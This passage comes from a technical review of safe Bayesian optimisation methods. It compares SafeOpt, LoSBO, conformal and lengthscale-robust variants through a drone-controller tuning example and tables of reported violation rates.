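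$$r \ge 2\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

which means that *r*² is at least 0.8 and *d* is at most 0.47. The algorithm therefore declares every setting within 0.47 lengthscales safe. If the function really is a draw from this Gaussian process, the chance that the setting at the edge is unsafe is 2.3%.

If the assumed lengthscale is four times the true one, the edge is still 0.47 assumed lengthscales from the reading, but this is 1.89 true lengthscales. The true correlation between the value at the edge and the reading is then only 0.17, so the correct mean is 0.17 and the correct standard deviation is 0.99. This setting has about a 43% chance of being unsafe. SafeOpt is also likely to test settings near the edge, because it selects for wide intervals.

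An engineer could easily end up with such a lengthscale. Fitting by maximum likelihood gives very long lengthscales when the readings are nearly equal, as they are likely to be in a small region around a factory setting.

The next reading may not reveal the mistake. With fixed hyperparameters, the scores affect the mean but not the interval's width. Suppose the engineer's second test is at the edge, 0.47 assumed lengthscales to the right, where the model predicts a score of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The table shows how far right the safe set extends after this test.

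| Second score | Distance from the model's prediction | New edge, in assumed lengthscales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 standard deviations below | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.2 standard deviations above | 1.08 |
| 3 | 4.7 standard deviations above | 2.11 |

A score of 3 is strong evidence that the function changes faster than the model assumes, which is a reason for caution. But the model extrapolates the increase and keeps the same error bars, so the region it classifies as safe is nearly twice as large as it would be after a score of 1.

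### The confidence factor and the RKHS norm

The 2.3% in the example assumes that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt's safety proof instead treats the function as fixed and unknown, with only the noise being random. It therefore needs a different assumption about how complicated the function can be, which it expresses with the RKHS norm. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions associated with a kernel. Its simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points:

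$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \|f\|^2=\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

With amplitude 1, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Functions that change quickly have larger norms, and any function that goes from −3 to 3 within one lengthscale has a norm of at least 6.8. If the assumed lengthscale is four times longer, the same change requires a norm of at least 24. The norm therefore depends on the kernel as well as the function, and a bound that is correct for one lengthscale may be badly wrong for another.

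If the readings are noise-free and the norm is at most *B*, the function always stays within *B* standard deviations of the mean. So if the norm is at most 2, the β of 2 in the drone example is justified and every setting within 0.47 lengthscales is certainly safe. If the norm is 10, a function can pass through the first reading and reach the threshold only 0.10 lengthscales away.

Noisy readings require a larger factor. One valid choice, which Fiedler and colleagues take from earlier theory, is

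$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here *R* limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, *K*ₜ is the covariance matrix of the tested settings, and δ is the accepted probability that the intervals fail anywhere at any time. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 0.01 and δ is 1%. After one test, the second term is 3.7. With a norm bound of 10, β is 13.7, and the lower limit is below zero even at the factory setting, where the drone scored 1. A second test there with the same score raises the lower limit to just above zero.

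The theory used in most earlier work gave even larger factors and included a quantity that is hard to compute, so programmers replaced β with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants did this, so none of them had the theory's guarantee.

A constant can work well in practice, as several groups have reported. But someone who relies on SafeOpt for safety cannot find a good constant by trial and error, because each failed trial would be a crash.

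The norm bound *B* is the harder problem. Mathematicians can express the RKHS norm in many ways, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. An engineer might know how quickly a drone's stability can change with one setting, but she is unlikely to know whether the norm of the resulting function is 3 or 30. If she chooses a very large bound to be safe, the algorithm may be unable to leave its starting point.

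### Violation rates in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often a band of two standard deviations contains the whole function. They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10, and for each function they fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to 10,000 noisy data sets. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of cases, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions.

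The training inputs came from only a quarter of the interval used to check the band. Far from the data, the band extends from −2 to 2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. Some of the failures therefore probably occurred where the model had no data.

A function outside the band does not always lead to an unsafe test, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran the search algorithms. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. Real-β-SafeOpt is their name for the version that calculates β from the theory, and LoSBO is their own alternative, described below. Final performance measures how far the value at the best setting found had risen from the threshold towards the true maximum.

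| Algorithm | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
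| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm bound, the algorithm was safe in every run, but nearly a third of the runs never started. Doubling the bound kept more than two thirds from starting. With a bound four times too low, the average violation rate was 0.859%, below the δ of 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and for one function the rate was 13.38%. An engineer has only one drone, so the average over 100 functions is a poor measure of her risk.

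Another test used functions from a Matérn kernel and gave the Gaussian process a lengthscale four times the true one. Fiedler and colleagues report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs. They do not name the algorithm alongside this figure, but it must be Real-β-SafeOpt, because the only other algorithm in the test was LoSBO, whose safety does not depend on the lengthscale.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* also reports violations in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. That is 9.43%, which is lower than the reported average of 12.57% over all functions, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The journal version repeats both. Either figure would be far above the 1% that the user asked for.

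These rates are much lower than the 43% in the drone example, but they measure something different. The 43% is the chance that one setting at the edge is unsafe when β is 2 and there is no slope limit. Real-β-SafeOpt failed in roughly one run in ten, even with a much larger β and a correct slope limit.

Both algorithms performed worse when the assumed lengthscale was five times too short than when it was too long. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions barely affected performance when the lengthscale was correct. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the choice of kernel, at least in this setting.

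### Assuming a maximum slope instead

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It requires a slope limit *L*, which SafeOpt already uses, and a limit *E* on the size of the noise. After a reading *y* at one setting, it adds every setting at distance *d* for which

$$y - E - L\,d \ge h$$

The true value at the tested setting is at least *y* − *E*, and the function can fall by at most *Ld* over a distance *d*, so the true value at the new setting is at least *h*. This guarantee is certain, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability.

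In the drone example, the first noise-free score is 1. If the engineer knows that the score changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, every setting within 0.5 units of the first is safe. The lengthscale does not matter, and a surprisingly high second score expands the safe set only as far as the slope limit allows.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next. A bad kernel can make the search slow but not unsafe, so the engineer can refit the hyperparameters during the search or change β freely. In the experiments, LoSBO found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt even when Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct kernel and norm. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to LoSBO's smaller β of 2, which makes the search less conservative within the safe set.

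The guarantee depends on the function's slope never exceeding the assumed limit. If the true maximum slope is 8 instead of 2, the score could reach zero at a distance of 0.125 units, a quarter of the distance that LoSBO declares safe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope from the function itself and added a 10% margin. Real users would not have such an accurate limit, and they cannot safely estimate it from tests during the search because those tests would themselves have to be safe.

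Still, a slope limit is easier to judge than an RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. For the drone, the engineer could ask whether a 10% change in the correction could plausibly halve the stability score, but has no comparable question to ask about the norm.

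LoSBO's guarantee also requires the noise to have a limit, so it would not strictly apply to Gaussian noise, which has none. And if a setting is only just safe, noise can push its reading below the threshold and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest doubling the noise limit *E* where false alarms would be a serious problem, as they did in their experiments.

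Unlike the original SafeOpt, whose proof depends on the choice of kernel, LoSBO has no proof that it eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they did not encounter any. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO requires a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three inputs. Fiedler and colleagues also propose LoS-GP-UCB, a variant that needs no grid and keeps the same safety guarantee, and they tested it on functions with up to ten inputs.

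### Allowing for a range of lengthscales

If the danger comes from a lengthscale that is too long, another remedy is to use the shortest plausible one. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) assumes that the function is drawn from a Gaussian process whose lengthscale is itself drawn from a known prior. The method uses the data to calculate a range that contains the lengthscale with, say, 95% probability. It then takes the standard deviation from the shortest lengthscale in that range and widens the band enough to cover every model in the range.

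In the drone example, suppose the range of lengthscales runs from the true value to four times that, and the engineer still calculates the mean with the longest. If she calculates the standard deviation with the shortest and keeps β at 2, the edge of the safe set moves from 1.89 to 0.53 true lengthscales. The chance that the setting at the edge is unsafe falls from 43% to about 4%. It stays slightly above 2.3% because the mean is still too optimistic.

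Capone and colleagues' theorem requires a much wider band than this. For one input, the number of standard deviations on each side is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell_{\max}}{\ell_{\min}}}\left(b+\frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\right)$$

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the ends of the range, *b* is the largest ordinary confidence factor within it, ‖*y*‖ is the length of the list of readings, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. The second term covers the differences between the models' mean predictions. With a single reading of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, *b* = 2 and the same range, the result is 2 × (2 + 20) = 44. The lower limit is then far below zero even at the setting the engineer has just tested.

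Capone and colleagues call the theoretical values of the scaling factor impractical and set it to 2 in their experiments. This is the same kind of shortcut that removed SafeOpt's guarantee, so their results show how well the method works in practice but do not test the theorem. The table gives some of their measurements of how often held-out readings fell outside the band.

| Data set | Training points | Ordinary GP | Average over hyperparameters | Capone and colleagues |
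|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |

Their method had the lowest miss rate, or tied for it, in every case, but a 35% miss rate on house prices would be unacceptable for a safety decision. The rates are also hard to interpret. According to the formula in the paper, a scaling factor of 2 gives a band of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, so 16% of values would fall outside it even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The formula also compares noisy readings with a band for the noise-free function, so noise may account for some of the misses. This would help explain how an ordinary Gaussian process could miss 98% of the robot-arm readings.

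Capone and colleagues tested the method more directly in a simulated control task. They used ten training points to design a controller for a robot arm with a single joint and ran it 100 times from random starting positions. Their controller kept the tracking error within the required limit, while controllers based on an ordinary Gaussian process or on an average over hyperparameters did not. The standard deviation from their method grew faster away from the training points, so their controller corrected more strongly there.

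The method depends on the data to rule out lengthscales that are too short. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) gives an example where this goes wrong. The function is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. Most of the readings came from the smooth part, so the posterior distribution of the lengthscale concentrated on values much longer than the correct one, even though the prior favoured short ones. The resulting band missed the bump, and averaging over lengthscales did not help.

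This function has a finite norm under the correct kernel, but a Gaussian process would almost never generate it, because typical draws are about equally rough everywhere. A range of lengthscales computed from the same posterior could easily exclude the correct one.

Researchers disagree about whether it is more reasonable to treat the function as random or fixed. Capone and colleagues regard the ability to learn a range of lengthscales from data as a strong argument for treating it as random. Fiedler and colleagues prefer a fixed function because SafeOpt is supposed to work for the one system the user has. The bump supports their concern, since an engineer whose drone has one sensitive setting is not helped by knowing that such drones are rare under her prior.

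### Shortening the lengthscale over time

Berkenkamp and colleagues' solution is to shorten the lengthscales gradually during the search, regardless of the data. The model then allows increasingly rough functions, eventually including the true one. They prove that their algorithm is no-regret even though it starts without the correct lengthscales or norm bound.

The regret of a test is the difference between the best possible value and the value obtained. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret approaches zero as the number of tests grows. This requires the lengthscales to shrink slowly, because if they shrink too fast, the model becomes uncertain everywhere and the algorithm explores forever.

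This guarantee is useful for someone tuning a machine-learning program, where a bad setting only wastes computing time. It does not protect the drone, because the average regret can approach zero even if the second test is a crash. A single bad result affects the average less and less as the tests accumulate.

The lengthscale is also most likely to be too long at the start, when the engineer has the least data. If it starts at four times the true value, SafeOpt would classify settings up to 1.89 true lengthscales away as safe on its first step, and later corrections would come too late. Capone and colleagues likewise conclude that this approach is not useful when safety depends on the posterior variance.

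### Tolerating a fixed share of failures

A user who can accept some failures does not need to assume anything about the shape of the function. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, adjust SafeOpt's confidence factor after every test according to whether the test was safe. Ordinary conformal prediction sets its interval widths from a fixed set of calibration errors, whereas the online version keeps updating the widths as results arrive.

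Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score *c* that determines the nominal coverage of the model's intervals. A score of 0.95 gives 95% intervals, with β = 1.96. After each test, the score changes by

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha')$$

where err is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and α′ is slightly lower than the failure rate that the user tolerates. When the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the algorithm returns to the settings that were known to be safe from the start. It stays there until enough safe tests have lowered the score.

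For example, suppose the engineer plans 100 tests and tolerates ten failures. With η = 1 and a starting score of 0.95, α′ is 0.09. Each safe test lowers the score by 0.09, and each failure raises it by 0.91. After five safe tests, the nominal coverage has fallen to 50% and β to 0.67. After ten, β is 0.06, and the algorithm accepts almost any setting with a predicted score above zero. A failure then raises β back to about 2. A smaller step size makes β change more gradually.

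Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any function and any kernel, the share of unsafe tests does not exceed the tolerated rate at the end of the planned run if feedback is noise-free. If the lengthscale is four times too long, failures accumulate quickly and the algorithm spends more time at the starting settings, but the limit still holds. With noisy feedback, the limit holds with a probability the user chooses, provided the user knows how likely large noise values are.

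Unlike in SafeOpt, the observed results therefore affect the confidence factor. But the method adjusts to failures only after they happen, and it becomes less cautious as long as nothing goes wrong. The limit applies to the whole run, so failures can still cluster. In the example, 50 safe tests in a row would lower the score so far that the next five tests could all be unsafe before the algorithm returned to its starting settings. Between failures, the same β applies to every setting, including those where the function is steep.

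Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests candidate drugs and wants to limit the number with side effects. Fiedler and colleagues mention robots that can crash without damage, which can explore faster if a few crashes are accepted. SAFE-BOCP does not replace SafeOpt in the cases SafeOpt is meant for, where even one failure is unacceptable.

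### Estimating the norm from data

Another way to rescue SafeOpt's original guarantee is to estimate the norm bound instead of guessing it. Of all the functions in the RKHS that pass through a set of noise-free readings, the Gaussian process's mean has the smallest norm, so the true function's norm must be at least as large. The square of the mean's norm is *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*, the same quantity that widens a Student-t process's error bars.

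The engineer could have used this as a warning. With scores of 1 at the factory setting and 3 at the edge, the smallest possible norm is 4.8, which exceeds the bound of 2 that would justify β = 2. She should therefore have stopped instead of accepting the larger safe set. With scores of 1 and 1, the smallest possible norm is 1.03, which is consistent with a bound of 2 but does not prove it.

Readings at a finite number of points can generally show only that an estimate of the norm is too low, because the function might have a narrow bump between them. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) assumes that the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. As readings fill the input space more densely, the norm of the mean rises towards the true norm, and under this assumption the remaining gap shrinks at a predictable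 rate. One can therefore fit a curve to the rising values and extrapolate to the limit.

The curve is

$$\|s_h\|^2 \approx c_1 - c_2\,h^{p}$$

where *s*ₕ is the mean fitted to readings with a largest gap of about *h*, and √*c*₁ is the estimate of the true norm. Suppose the squared norm is 40 when *h* is 1, 45 when it is 0.5 and 47.5 when it is 0.25. Each halving of the gap adds half as much as the previous one, so the limit is 50 and the estimated norm is 7.07. The readings alone prove only that the norm is at least 6.89. A second algorithm adds up estimated limits on all the future increases, to give an upper bound.

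Wenzel and colleagues describe this as the first such method with a rigorous theoretical foundation. An earlier method assumed that the norm of the mean grows exponentially. The theory describes how fast the gap shrinks in the long run, but a finite set of readings does not show whether that pattern has begun, so the fitted limit is still an estimate.

The method applies to kernels such as the Matérn but not to the squared exponential, for which mathematicians have not yet proved the necessary results. It also requires noise-free readings from across the whole input space, and every reading must be safe to take.

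This last condition limits its use for safe exploration, because the engineer cannot take readings across the whole range of settings when most of that range may be dangerous. Readings from the safe set alone would let her estimate how complicated the function is within that set.

Wenzel and colleagues mention a more suitable application: training a fast model to imitate a slow but reliable controller. Engineers can run the slow controller on a computer for any input without risk, then use the norm estimate to limit the fast model's errors before anything moves.

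### Calibrating the starting model

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) say in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* that it is common to model the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process and test only where safety is highly probable under the model. This works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right when the search begins.

One way to improve the starting model is to widen its intervals until they contain enough of a held-out set of readings, as Tonini and colleagues propose for safe exploration of industrial processes. This works surprisingly well in the drone example. Suppose the engineer takes several noise-free readings very close to the factory setting, where she is confident of safety. With a lengthscale four times too long, the model's standard deviations there are about a quarter of what they should be, so her held-out errors are about four times larger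 than predicted. If she multiplies every standard deviation by four and keeps β at 2, the edge of the safe set moves from 1.89 to 0.50 true lengthscales, and the chance that the setting at the edge is unsafe falls from 43% to about 3%.

The correction succeeds because the function in this example is equally rough everywhere, so errors near the factory setting indicate how large they will be farther out. A real drone might respond gently to small changes and then begin to oscillate once the controller's corrections pass a certain strength. The held-out readings would then match the model well, the scaling factor would stay close to 1, and the safe set could include settings that make the drone oscillate.
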